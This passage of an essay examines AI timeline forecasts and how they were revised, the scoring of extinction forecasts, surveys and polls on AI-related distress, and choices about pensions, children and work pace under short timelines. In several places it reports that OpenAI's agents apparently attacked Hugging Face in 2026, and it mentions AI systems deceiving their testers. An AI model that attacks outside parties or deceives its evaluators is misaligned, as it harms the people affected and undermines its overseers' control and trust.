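The agreement between the methods is less impressive because the authors chose many of the inputs themselves, and they acknowledged they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already thought. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple version's results when he chose his inputs for the speed method.

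A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that Kokotajlo's median date for expert-level AI was now less than two and a half years away, yet his forecasts and Lifland's had come no closer together. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Both men had the same data and model, so most of the remaining difference must come from judgement.

### Marking their own homework

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measures the project had forecast was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 70–90% of the prediction. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

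The AI Futures Project reported several wrong predictions. The scenario has China's government bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and put enormous effort into getting computing power, which doesn't seem to have happened. AI companies' security was worse than predicted. The biggest numerical miss was on public interest in AI, which didn't increase in the survey the project had chosen. The project also said it had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because METR's early study of the question hadn't yet come out.

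The authors said they might have chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than it had been a year earlier. A commenter replied that he trusted the survey more than their impression, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. One of the authors agreed that readers who knew nothing else should trust the survey too. The authors had included public interest, although he pointed out that they could have left it out because it has no effect on how fast AI improves. He said leaving it out would have made the predicted pace look more accurate and their timelines shorter.

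They dropped some other old predictions from the August calculation, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025. They disclosed this, but it means faster progress may not explain all of the rise from 65% to 70–90%. Scores from an outside grader working from a fixed list would be more convincing.

### Did they revise honestly?

Kokotajlo's team included dates and definitions in its forecasts and explained its mistakes in detail. Before the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo had written down what would change his mind. For example, he would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. The team moved its dates later during 2025, earlier in April 2026, and slightly earlier again that August.

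The time left until the predicted date has both grown and shrunk. In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about four and a half years away. By January 2026 it was almost five years away, but in August it was under two and a half.

The forecasters' longer record looks worse. Kokotajlo's median moved steadily earlier, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 at the end of 2022. Lifland's also moved only earlier, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Some of the early figures are reconstructions, and they are for slightly different questions. But someone who revises in the same direction for years has probably been changing their mind too slowly. Fear could produce this pattern, and so could a cautious person's reluctance to believe how fast AI was improving.

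Kokotajlo also wrote in December 2025 that he expected his next revision to be towards somewhat shorter timelines, partly because of private information. Someone who expects to move their forecast earlier should usually do so immediately, unless they think a small move earlier is likely but also see a slight chance of a large move later. He didn't give this as his reason, and readers had no way to check information he couldn't share.

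In August the team decided that its dates would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which will make future mistakes harder to identify. Until then it had never been clear about whether the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down on purpose. The new assumption is sensible, and it makes the forecast useful to people deciding whether to slow AI down. But OpenAI had already halted some work that summer. If 2028 passes without an Automated Coder, the team will be able to blame the pauses, and it may be right. It could address this now by saying how much delay it would attribute to a pause of a given length.

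### Scoring a forecast of extinction

All of these revisions were about when AI will reach some level of ability. Forecasts of extinction are much harder to check. Suppose Farid gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and Grace gives it 1%. If everyone is still alive ten years later, Farid had given that outcome a 90% chance and Grace 99%, so the evidence favours Grace by only 1.1 to 1. A friend who had thought them equally likely to be right should now think there is about a 48% chance that Farid was right and a 52% chance that Grace was.

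If Farid and Grace made the same forecasts every decade and nothing ever happened, the friend would have to wait 32 decades for the evidence against Farid to reach 20 to 1. People would be wrong to make fun of Farid after the first decade, and he would be wrong to take his survival as a sign that his 10% had been about right.

Scoring extinction forecasts also favours low probabilities, because people can only check the forecasts if extinction hasn't happened. Someone who always puts the chance at zero will therefore have a perfect score at every check.

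Forecasts of AGI are easier to test than forecasts of doom because people usually give them larger probabilities. If one person gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and another gave it 10%, and it didn't arrive by then, the evidence would favour the second person's forecast by 1.8 to 1. But a late arrival is almost no evidence about how dangerous AGI would be if it came, so someone who moves their date from 2028 to 2035 and stays just as worried about AGI itself isn't explaining anything away. For the same reason, if January 2028, when Valentine wants people to look again, is uneventful, people should revise their timelines more than their view of the danger.

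Survival past the predicted date counts more heavily against a very confident forecast of doom. If Farid had given extinction within ten years a 95% chance, his survival would count against him by about 20 to 1, and his friend's confidence in his view should drop from 50% to under 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly that confident, but their warning has no date and applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, so the years that pass before then can't prove it wrong. Their views could still be tested on less drastic predictions, such as how often AI systems will try to deceive the people testing them, if they wrote the numbers down beforehand.

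## What the expectation of doom does to mental health

Few researchers have studied how believing a forecast of extinction affects people, although they could do so without waiting to learn whether the forecast is right. The most-quoted numbers come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast and runs an organisation of the same name. Most of the other evidence comes from opinion polls and from therapists talking to reporters.

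### Greenberg's survey

Clearer Thinking posted on the Effective Altruism Forum to recruit volunteers for a survey about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems. The post's examples were existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological and nuclear safety. People who had left such work could also take part. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the EA movement, that each question got about 60 to 110 answers. Respondents were typically 25 to 45 years old, with less than ten years in their field.

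The median respondent ticked six problems on a list. Difficulty switching off after work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer people reported loneliness (32%), depression or hopelessness (29%), relationship trouble (28%) or fear of death, whether their own or someone else's (22%). About half (52%) said their problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

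The most common problems on this list aren't obviously about doom. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", because the need in the world is effectively unlimited. A campaigner against factory farms could have written the same thing. When people described their difficulties in their own words, only about 9% mentioned fear of death, the item closest to an expectation of extinction. That was the lowest figure Greenberg gave.

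People often retell the results as if everyone in the survey worked on AI safety. One forum writer used them to argue that AI safety has a serious mental health problem, and admitted only in a footnote that the respondents came from several causes. The writer assumed that the AI safety workers among them had similar or worse mental health, but hadn't checked. The writer also cited an AI model's estimate that the field loses 6–7% of its output to such problems. Greenberg's percentages cover all the causes together, so they can't support a figure that specific.

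The sample was also small, at approximately 80 people according to Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed Greenberg for the podcast. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points for a figure near 50%, and this one was far from random. People who are struggling have more reason to spend ten minutes on a survey about psychological challenges. If people with anxiety about their work were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, a true rate of 37% would produce Greenberg's 54%. The bias could also go the other way, since exhausted people may skip optional surveys.

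Greenberg gave the interview in mid-June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his figures can't reflect how people reacted to either event.

Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the survey gave them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health, and one said it had largely cured their hopelessness. People whose mental health worsened because of the work are more likely to have quit and less likely to have seen the survey, so we don't know which experience is more common.

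### Is it the doom or the job?

Zsolt Kelly Bene, a commenter on the EA Forum, questioned whether work on existential risk is unusually bad for people. He used GPT to find comparable figures for early-career academics, who also tend to be young and ambitious and to work long hours in competitive jobs.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Work and rest | 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
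| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 24% had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% severely or very severely lonely, during Covid |
| Leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving over mental health |

The academic figures come from several studies that asked different questions, and most used stricter criteria. Anyone who sometimes worries about work could tick "anxiety or worry", whereas the 17% includes only PhD students with clinically significant symptoms. Comparing 54% with 17% would therefore exaggerate the difference between the groups.

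Clinical disorders are almost as hard to compare. One forum estimate is that about half of the PhD students with symptoms would be diagnosed if they all sought a diagnosis, so about 12% of all PhD students would be diagnosed with depression and 8.5% with an anxiety disorder. In a sample of 80, that would be about ten people with depression and seven with an anxiety disorder. Greenberg's "very few" could be slightly or well below those numbers, so his respondents may be doing somewhat better than PhD students on this measure.

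The commenter argued more broadly that people have a motive to blame their distress on the end of the world, because it is more flattering to suffer over humanity's fate than over long hours, competition for status and not knowing where you'll work next year. A critic replied that academia is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs, while AI safety is fairly well funded. If AI safety workers feel as bad as academics without those pressures, the critic argued, the subject itself must be part of the cause.

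Jobs in AI safety are often insecure. By one 2025 estimate, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff. Training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. One programme followed 18 of its fellows for five months after their extensions ended, and found that about three had jobs at established organisations and about three were unemployed. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* sketches a man who cares about AI risk but is demoralised by the job market. He applies to one organisation after another, gets rejected everywhere, and takes an ordinary job to pay his bills.

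Insecure work doesn't fully explain burnout in academia either. *Burning out for Academia* (Hanitzsch, Markiewitz and Bodker, 2023) surveyed 1,027 media and communication researchers and found that four in five had some risk of burnout, with similar results across employment conditions. But 53% of those in non-permanent jobs had considered leaving academia within the next year, compared with 44% of all respondents. If AI safety is similar, insecure jobs could explain why some people think of leaving without explaining the burnout.

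Greenberg's survey could help separate fear of extinction from general moral pressure, because people who work on animal welfare also confront enormous suffering but don't usually expect it to kill them by 2032. If AI safety workers were much more anxious, fear of extinction would be a better explanation. But with 40 people in each group, a comparison would miss a difference of 20 percentage points more often than not.

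The two explanations also overlap. Someone who thinks there are three years left may work every weekend and burn out as a result. Both the belief and the job would have contributed to the burnout, and expecting a longer timeline might help as much as having a better manager.

### Checking the news to feel safe

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They said that many clients feel a kind of high at first, because they have learned something important and found a purpose. Later, some live as if in a permanent low-grade emergency, compulsively checking the news and unable to slow down. Others swing between frantic work and collapse, or decide that nothing they do matters. Some can no longer relate to close friends who disagree with them about questions like whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty. Therapists mostly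 see people who are doing badly, so these accounts show what forms distress takes but not how common it is.

Greenberg has an explanation for why the checking doesn't make people calmer. Exposure to something frightening usually reduces fear, but he has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of flying. The friend studies the weather reports before each trip and cancels if they aren't perfect. After a safe landing, the friend learns that flying is safe if you check the weather obsessively, and so keeps checking. Similarly, a person who reads every new AI forecast and then gets through the day may come to feel that reading forecasts keeps them safe.

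Rodriguez objected that flying is safe and AI may not be. Greenberg's explanation still holds, because reading a forecast doesn't reduce the danger even if the forecast is right. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, an alarming article only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. He was talking about individual articles, most of which repeat the same news, so his guess could hold even for a year like 2026, when forecasts changed several times and OpenAI's agents attacked a company.

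This pattern can be much worse in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, an Arabic report on AI worries in therapy, describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire with OCD. After reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, she thought about AI almost continuously for several days. She feels that continuing to think about a danger will somehow keep her safe from it. She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe that keeps pricking her while she is busy with other things.

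Her OCD seems to have come before the forecasts, and nothing in the report suggests that AI caused it. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* similarly reports that people with generalised anxiety disorder may feel more intense distress over AI. So the same article about AGI in 2030 could severely distress one reader and leave another unaffected, even if both believe it. An average over everyone would hide this difference, because a small average effect is compatible with a severe effect on a few people.

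### What the public is worried about

Pollsters have much larger samples than Greenberg, but they mostly ask what people think about AI rather than how they feel. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest comparable record. The table shows the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

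| Year | All adults | Aged 18–29 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% |

Almost all the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Since then, concern has kept growing among young adults but has fallen from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The question doesn't mention extinction, so someone who is tired of talking to chatbots could count as more concerned than excited. Pew did the 2026 survey in June, before the July attack, so the results don't include any reaction to it.

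Polls show a different pattern for concern about extinction, which fell after 2023 and rose again during 2025. In 2023 YouGov found that 46% of American citizens were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, which put AI fifth among nine possible causes. By late 2024 the figure was 36% among adults and 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the figure for conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

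AI timelines got shorter between 2023 and 2024, yet fewer people were concerned about extinction at the end of that period. Liberals and conservatives had access to the same forecasts, but only liberals became more worried. A closer date may have frightened some people, but politics and the amount of news coverage probably matter more for most of the public.

In September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported on a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These results don't mean that most Americans expect to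 die, because a person who gives extinction a 5% chance could reasonably say that they are concerned and that the risk is moderate.

Coxon's post spread very widely, but public opinion of AI barely changed. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, so chance alone could produce a change that small.

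Even people who think extinction is likely often don't treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a June poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all respondents, didn't rank AI that highly. "Don't care" is a harsh description, since they may think extinction will happen long after their deaths or that no politician can prevent it, or they may have given a quick answer to a strange question. Someone who tells a pollster they expect extinction isn't necessarily distressed by it.

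### Two fears under one name

Therapists and journalists use "AI anxiety" for fears that have little in common. Boston 25 News' *1 in 4 Americans are anxious about AI*, which was supplied by Thriveworks, covers job security, privacy, climate change, deepfake pornography, unwanted features in apps and existential dread. The figure in its title comes from a report by Thriveworks, a therapy company that sells treatment for anxiety. The article also cites a study of more than 20,000 adults in which heavier users of AI had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. That finding is about using AI, and heavy users don't necessarily fear it.

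Even the word "existential" doesn't reliably mean human extinction. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, quotes the San Francisco psychiatrist Tracy Foose describing "a form of existential terror" after she realised that someone could make a video of her so convincing that she might believe it herself.

Of the two main fears about AI in therapy, losing work seems to be more common than extinction. Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, a Romanian article based on a CNBC report, quotes a New York psychologist who said in January 2026 that the fear he heard most often was of becoming useless. After the September warnings, therapists mentioned humanity's future more often. Candice Thompson, who treats mostly tech workers in Silicon Valley, said she had never seen an existential threat like this in her career. About half the therapists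 at an Oregon workshop on AI said clients had raised existential worries about it. But reporters were asking about extinction by then, and therapists who attend such a workshop may have more clients than usual who talk about AI.

CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) shows how easily fear of extinction gets mixed up with other fears about AI. It opens with Coxon's warning about extinction, and two therapists in it say more of their clients are anxious about AI. But one of them thinks much of the anxiety comes from uncertainty in the job market, and a student interviewed for the article is mainly worried about privacy.

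Different things would relieve the fear of losing work and the fear of extinction. A guaranteed income would relieve much of the fear about jobs, though people who lose a career can also lose their sense of purpose, as a psychologist at the American Psychological Association told the Post. It would not relieve the fear of extinction. An effective international ban on superintelligence might, but existing models could still replace many workers. Someone who expects AGI soon may well have both fears, and would then need help with both.

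Polls support treating the fear of extinction and the fear of job loss separately. In the late 2024 poll, 36% of people were concerned about extinction, while 72% were not concerned about losing their own jobs or hours to AI, so more people feared for humanity than for their own work. During 2025, YouGov found that concern about extinction rose while the share expecting AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. The same person can therefore have both fears, and different news can affect each one.

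People also distinguish between their own jobs and everyone else's. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, only 29% worried about losing their own job or hours. Thirty percent of that sample weren't working, so this is about 41% of those with jobs.

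### What experiments and repeated surveys have measured

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people different accounts of AI and found that the catastrophic ones didn't make them less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. One objection to extinction stories is that they make people forget this harm, but people seem able to worry about both, at least during a survey.

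Hoes and Gilardi measured people's concern, as Menon and Zhang did in their experiment with three dates. But someone can be more concerned about AI for ten minutes and still sleep well that night. To measure effects on mental health, researchers would have to give people a standard questionnaire for anxiety or depression and repeat it some weeks later. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that does this with stories about AI extinction. Such an experiment would also raise an ethical problem, because the people most likely to suffer are those with conditions like OCD, and researchers might have to exclude them.

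No study seems to have followed the same people as their timelines shortened, so we can't easily tell whether short timelines make people anxious or anxious people are quicker to accept short timelines.

The closest evidence is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), although the survey had no questions about extinction, timelines or distress. It reports the answers of 1,241 Americans surveyed in both February–March and June–July 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years showed no clear change, falling by 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.1 to +2.3), but the same people became much more opposed to new data centres near their homes. The survey ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack.

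Annenberg's survey suggests that the missing study is feasible. It kept 93% of its respondents from one round to the next. If 27% of them thought extinction was likely, as in Jain's poll, the panel would include more than 300 such people. Annenberg would only need to also ask respondents when they expect AGI, how dangerous they think it would be, and how they have been feeling.

### What climate and nuclear fears can add

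The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares worry about AI to depression over climate change. In both cases, she told the New York Times, people feel that something is deeply wrong but that acting would be futile, and the depression then becomes diffuse. If she is right, whether people act depends more on whether they think they can do anything about the danger than on how bad they think it is.

CleanTechnica's *Climate Anxiety Survey* (2022) reports that, of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 75% said the future was frightening and more than half said humanity was doomed. Yet 30% chose "optimistic" to describe how climate change made them feel. One commenter on the EA Forum noted that Europe's green parties hadn't seen a huge surge in support, even though so many young people expected doom. Similarly, most voters in Jain's poll who expected extinction didn't make AI a priority.

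VICE's *Fifty-six percent of young people think humanity is doomed* describes two young people who reacted in opposite ways. Lichen, who was frightened by wildfires in Australia, wants to become an environmental journalist and says taking action helps. Her experience resembles that of Greenberg's respondents who felt better once they started working on the risk. Malika, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, says climate anxiety has made her existing mental health problems worse. Her experience resembles that of the mother with OCD. But two teenagers' experiences aren't enough to predict who will react which way. Malika also grew up swimming in a polluted river that made her ill, so her fear comes partly from something that has already happened to her.

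People who are less depressed find it easier to act, so we can't conclude from such cases that action cures anxiety. Treatment provides somewhat better evidence that activity can improve mood. In behavioural activation, which Greenberg describes as one of the most effective treatments for depression, patients do things they used to enjoy even when they expect to get nothing out of them, and they usually feel better than they predicted. But these activities are things like seeing friends. Campaigning against extinction might work less well, particularly for someone who reads about extinction all day for work.

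Nuclear war may be the closer comparison for AI extinction, because it could also kill a large share of humanity suddenly. Greenberg points out that people in the early 1960s were deeply afraid of it and had good reason to be. The weapons still exist, but few people now think about them every day, so this kind of fear can fade while the danger remains. The fall in concern about AI extinction between 2023 and 2024 suggests the same can happen with AI.

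People who follow AI timelines may find it harder to get used to the danger than people who feared nuclear war did. Forecasters publish median dates for AGI and revise them every few months, but nobody did this for nuclear war. Someone who has just got used to expecting AGI in 2033 may read next spring that the date is now 2029, and have to adjust again.

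## How to live and work under short timelines

People who expect AGI within ten years still have to decide whether to pay into a pension, finish a degree or have a child. Some have rearranged their lives and others have changed almost nothing, even when their forecasts are similar.

### What people have changed

Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, the London essayist recalls an alignment researcher cheerfully saying at a party in the summer of 2022 that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension. The essayist then spent several weeks wondering whether to cut their own contributions. Several readers replied that they were still paying in. Another said they regretted every payment, after a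 week in which Google announced its Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI its video generator, Sora.

In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, someone whose timeline shortened by about twenty years in a few months compares the experience to a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, and antidepressants helped. They moved their career to AI and now donate only to work on existential risk. They spend more freely and throw more parties, but still save for retirement.

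Another parent in the EA movement opted out of workplace pensions. When their timeline shortened sharply in 2020, they put off having a second child, although they and their wife both really wanted one. The parent spends two-thirds of their time in San Francisco while their family lives in Boston. With the thirty-year timeline they had in 2019, they would probably have tried to settle in Boston, even if their work suffered somewhat.

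Some changes are smaller. One LessWrong reader planned a long-postponed trip to Thailand, stopped thinking much about long-term health, and decided not to get an uncomfortable mouth guard for teeth grinding. They still avoid eating too much junk food because it makes them feel bad straight away. They also stopped worrying about dying in a car crash, reasoning that their life was now worth less in expectation. For most people, that reasoning doesn't justify such a large change. In the earlier example, AI shortened Carla's expected remaining life of fifty years by 3.4 years, which would justify being about 7% less careful on the road.

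Students have an especially hard choice because most of the benefit of studying comes later. Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 but later left. According to Futurism, she told Forbes she was "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". A 15-year-old commenting on *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* didn't know whether to prepare for exams that might be irrelevant in five years. In the same discussion, a 51-year-old part-time professor told young readers they were "extremely likely" to reach their thirties and forties, and another reader asked him to put a number on that. The professor also advised young readers to choose their courses carefully but keep going to lectures, because people who skip a subject's foundations can think they understand it better than they do.

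### What the risk does to a pension

A risk of catastrophe in effect adds to a person's discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they value future money less than money now. If Carla's 6% risk over ten years comes from a constant yearly risk *h*, then (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.94, so *h* is about 0.6%. If she used to discount future money by 3% a year, she should now use about 3.6%, which barely changes the case for saving. A 50% risk over ten years is about 7% a year and would raise her rate to roughly 10%.

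If she is 35, plans to retire at 65, and her savings earn 4% a year after inflation, every $1,000 she saves today will grow to about $3,240 by the time she retires. The table multiplies this by her chance of surviving AI until then, ignoring other causes of death.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | Chance of surviving it to 65 | Expected value of $1,000 saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $3,240 |
| 6% in the first decade, then none | 94% | $3,050 |
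| 6% in every decade | 83% | $2,690 |
| 50% in the first decade, then none | 50% | $1,620 |
| 50% in every decade | 12.5% | $405 |

If the risk of dying is 50% in every decade, she expects to get back less than she put in. But if the danger ends after ten years, she still expects to gain by saving, even though she has only a 50% chance of surviving. Many people with short timelines think that superintelligence will either kill everyone soon after it arrives or turn out to be safe, so they have more reason to save than someone who expects the same danger every decade. Carla does too, since most of her risk falls in the first ten years.

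The first few thousand dollars of savings might keep a retired person out of poverty, while the last few thousand might pay for a nicer holiday. Even someone with a one-in-eight chance of reaching retirement might therefore want some savings.

### Abundance and lost jobs

AI could also make savings unnecessary without killing anyone. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk expects AI to create so much abundance that retirement savings won't matter.

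*How much money should we be saving for retirement* (Denkenberger, 2025) proposes a rule that covers both possibilities. People should estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. If Carla thinks there is an 85% chance that it will arrive by then, she would save 15% of the usual amount under this rule. Her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by then is under 10%. Most of the cut comes from assuming that survivors won't need their savings, so the rule depends much more on Musk being right than on Soares being right.

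Denkenberger offers the rule as a rough draft and thinks people might want to save somewhat more than it implies, because governments might not pay everyone an income, or might pay too little. He makes a bigger exception for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, though he suspects that being able to change careers quickly would help them more than savings.

A computer science student commenting on *How much money should we be saving for retirement* plans to hedge against unemployment by buying shares in AI companies. The shares should rise if AI replaces programmers and his wages fall, while if AI disappoints, he loses money on the shares but probably keeps his job. This is a sensible hedge, provided that shareholders still get paid after AGI.

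The economist Schrager argues that people save to protect themselves against an uncertain future, so uncertainty about AI is a reason to keep saving. She considers a future in which the data centres don't pay off, the stock market stays down for years and governments struggle to meet their obligations to pensioners. She grants that there would be no need to save if AI killed everyone, but says that possibility shouldn't dictate anyone's retirement strategy. That is good advice for someone with Carla's 6%, but someone who expects a 50% risk in every decade needs an argument that the figure is wrong, which she doesn't give.

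### Choices that are hard to undo

Forecasts change much faster than most people can change their lives. In February 2024, a LessWrong commenter who then worked at OpenAI gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving that year, another 15% in 2025, and about 50% within three years. Few people would say AGI arrived in either of the first two years. His forecast could still have been reasonable, since he gave those years a combined chance of only 30%. But someone who had acted on it would be glad to have made choices they could reverse.

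A person who stops saving for retirement can start again, though the delay costs money. According to an anecdote popular on LessWrong, some researchers at the RAND Corporation gave up on retirement savings after the Second World War because they thought nuclear war was so likely. One commenter pointed out that they could presumably have resumed saving once they saw that they had survived. If Carla planned to save the same amount every year from 35 to 65 but skipped the first five years, she would retire with about 26% less. To catch up, she would have to save 35% more in each of the remaining 25 years. She might also lose five years of employer matching contributions.

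Some people avoid retirement accounts because they want to be able to spend the money before AGI arrives. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the EA movement, argues that this is often a mistake in the US. Savers pay income tax on money before putting it into a Roth account, and they can usually withdraw these contributions early without a penalty. A critic replied that if someone had done well from AI shares, their account would be mostly growth. Withdrawing that growth early could cost up to 47% in tax and penalties, compared with 23.8% in an ordinary account. Kaufman's own example, which used mid-range tax rates, showed a much smaller difference.

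A student who takes a leave of absence can usually return, and one who drops out may have to reapply, but either can still study at 30. A couple who keep postponing a child may eventually be unable to have one. The parent who put off a second child in 2020 could have had one by now, and described the delay with obvious regret. Another couple had a daughter despite thinking that the world was probably doomed. Her mother wrote her a letter saying they might not be able to offer her a good world, but hoped to offer "a good childhood".

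Some choices make sense on almost any timeline. One LessWrong commenter tries to live so that they wouldn't regret it if the world ended in five years, which mostly means seeing friends and family and working towards goals they care about. They think the world probably won't end, and that this is good advice even if it doesn't.

### Sprint now, sprint later or keep a steady pace

People who work on AI safety also disagree about how hard to work. One argument for giving up weekends now is that if AGI is three years away, work postponed for four years will come too late to help. But people who work too hard may burn out, as more than half of Greenberg's respondents said they had, and the forecast may be wrong.

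The numbers in this example are invented. Hana produces one unit of useful work a year at a steady pace. If she sprints, she produces 1.5 units a year for two years, then burns out and manages only half a unit a year. The sprint puts her ahead for the first four years and behind after that. After ten years she has produced 7 units, compared with 10 at a steady pace.

Suppose AGI will arrive in either two years or ten, and someone who sprints will gain one unit of work if it comes early but burn out and lose three if it comes late. She should sprint only if she thinks the early date is more than 75% likely. If she has only a 50% chance of burning out, and still gains one unit when she doesn't, the threshold falls to 50%. If burnout is certain but work is worth ten times as much when AGI comes early, as David assumed when choosing his research, the threshold is about 23%. So two people with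 the same timeline can sensibly choose different paces if they differ in how easily they burn out or in how much they think work is worth when AGI comes early.

In a post on the EA Forum, an organiser at PauseAI US argues for working at a steady pace. The organiser suspects that many people repeat "three years" like a mantra, to tell themselves they only have to keep going until they either succeed or die. Some are so burnt out that they can start to see an upside to dying. In the organiser's experience, panic also leads people to choose worse projects. New volunteers get frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation, and would rather make a video that might go viral. When the organiser defends a plan that will take three to six years longer, volunteers accuse them of not taking the danger seriously.

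A reader asked whether this meant giving up on the scenarios with the shortest timelines. The organiser replied by asking whether people were actually working on those scenarios, or panicking and talking themselves out of any real work because it would take too long. That is a fair question to ask a particular volunteer, but it doesn't refute the case for sprinting. Some useful projects take only a few months, such as testing a new model or briefing a politician before a vote. The organiser, who runs a campaign group, also has a reason to prefer volunteers who stay.

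In the discussion of *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, an activist in their forties who had cared about superintelligence since their twenties described an even slower pace. They had seen many fellow activists from the 2000s burn out, and thought they had escaped because they only ever helped when it was easy and fun. They asked whether the young author could sustain their pace. The author said they were lucky to have a very high threshold for burnout, and that AI tools made it fun to get more done.

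Those tools are one reason to sprint later. If AI makes an hour of research worth three hours in 2028, a researcher might do better to rest and learn now, then work flat out when the tools are better and there are more dangerous models to study. But it is hard to know when to start. METR and one of its researchers disagreed in autumn 2026 about whether AI research had already accelerated dramatically, so anyone waiting for an obvious signal could start too late. People who plan to sprint later will also need the skills and contacts by then.

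### If everyone chooses the fast projects

David gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years but assigned 71% of the value of his work to that case. If a hundred people reason as he does and each plans for the case with the larger share of value, all of them will work on projects that produce results within five years. None of them will train the researchers or build the institutions that would matter if AGI took twenty years.

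This would be a poor result even if David's numbers were exactly right, because the hundredth person on a project usually adds less than the first. If each doubling of the number of people working on one case adds the same amount of good in that case, the best split is 71 people on early AGI and 29 on later AGI. David's percentage is a reasonable guide to how the whole group should divide its effort, but he should check what the other 99 are doing before he chooses his own project. If they are all rushing, he can probably do more good by starting something slow.

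A commenter on *How much money should we be saving for retirement* argued that short timelines make some animal welfare campaigns less attractive to donors, because companies promise changes many years away that might then never happen. That could be right for one donor, but if every donor followed the argument, the animals would be no better off in worlds where AGI came late.

The portfolio argument can't justify every slow project. If people became confident that AGI would arrive within five years, the best split would move much closer to putting all effort into fast projects. The argument also depends on someone being able to see what everyone else is doing, which is easier for a large foundation than for a student choosing a thesis.

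### Yudkowsky's three methods

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world. He answers at greater length in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, and warns that his answer probably won't help anyone else.

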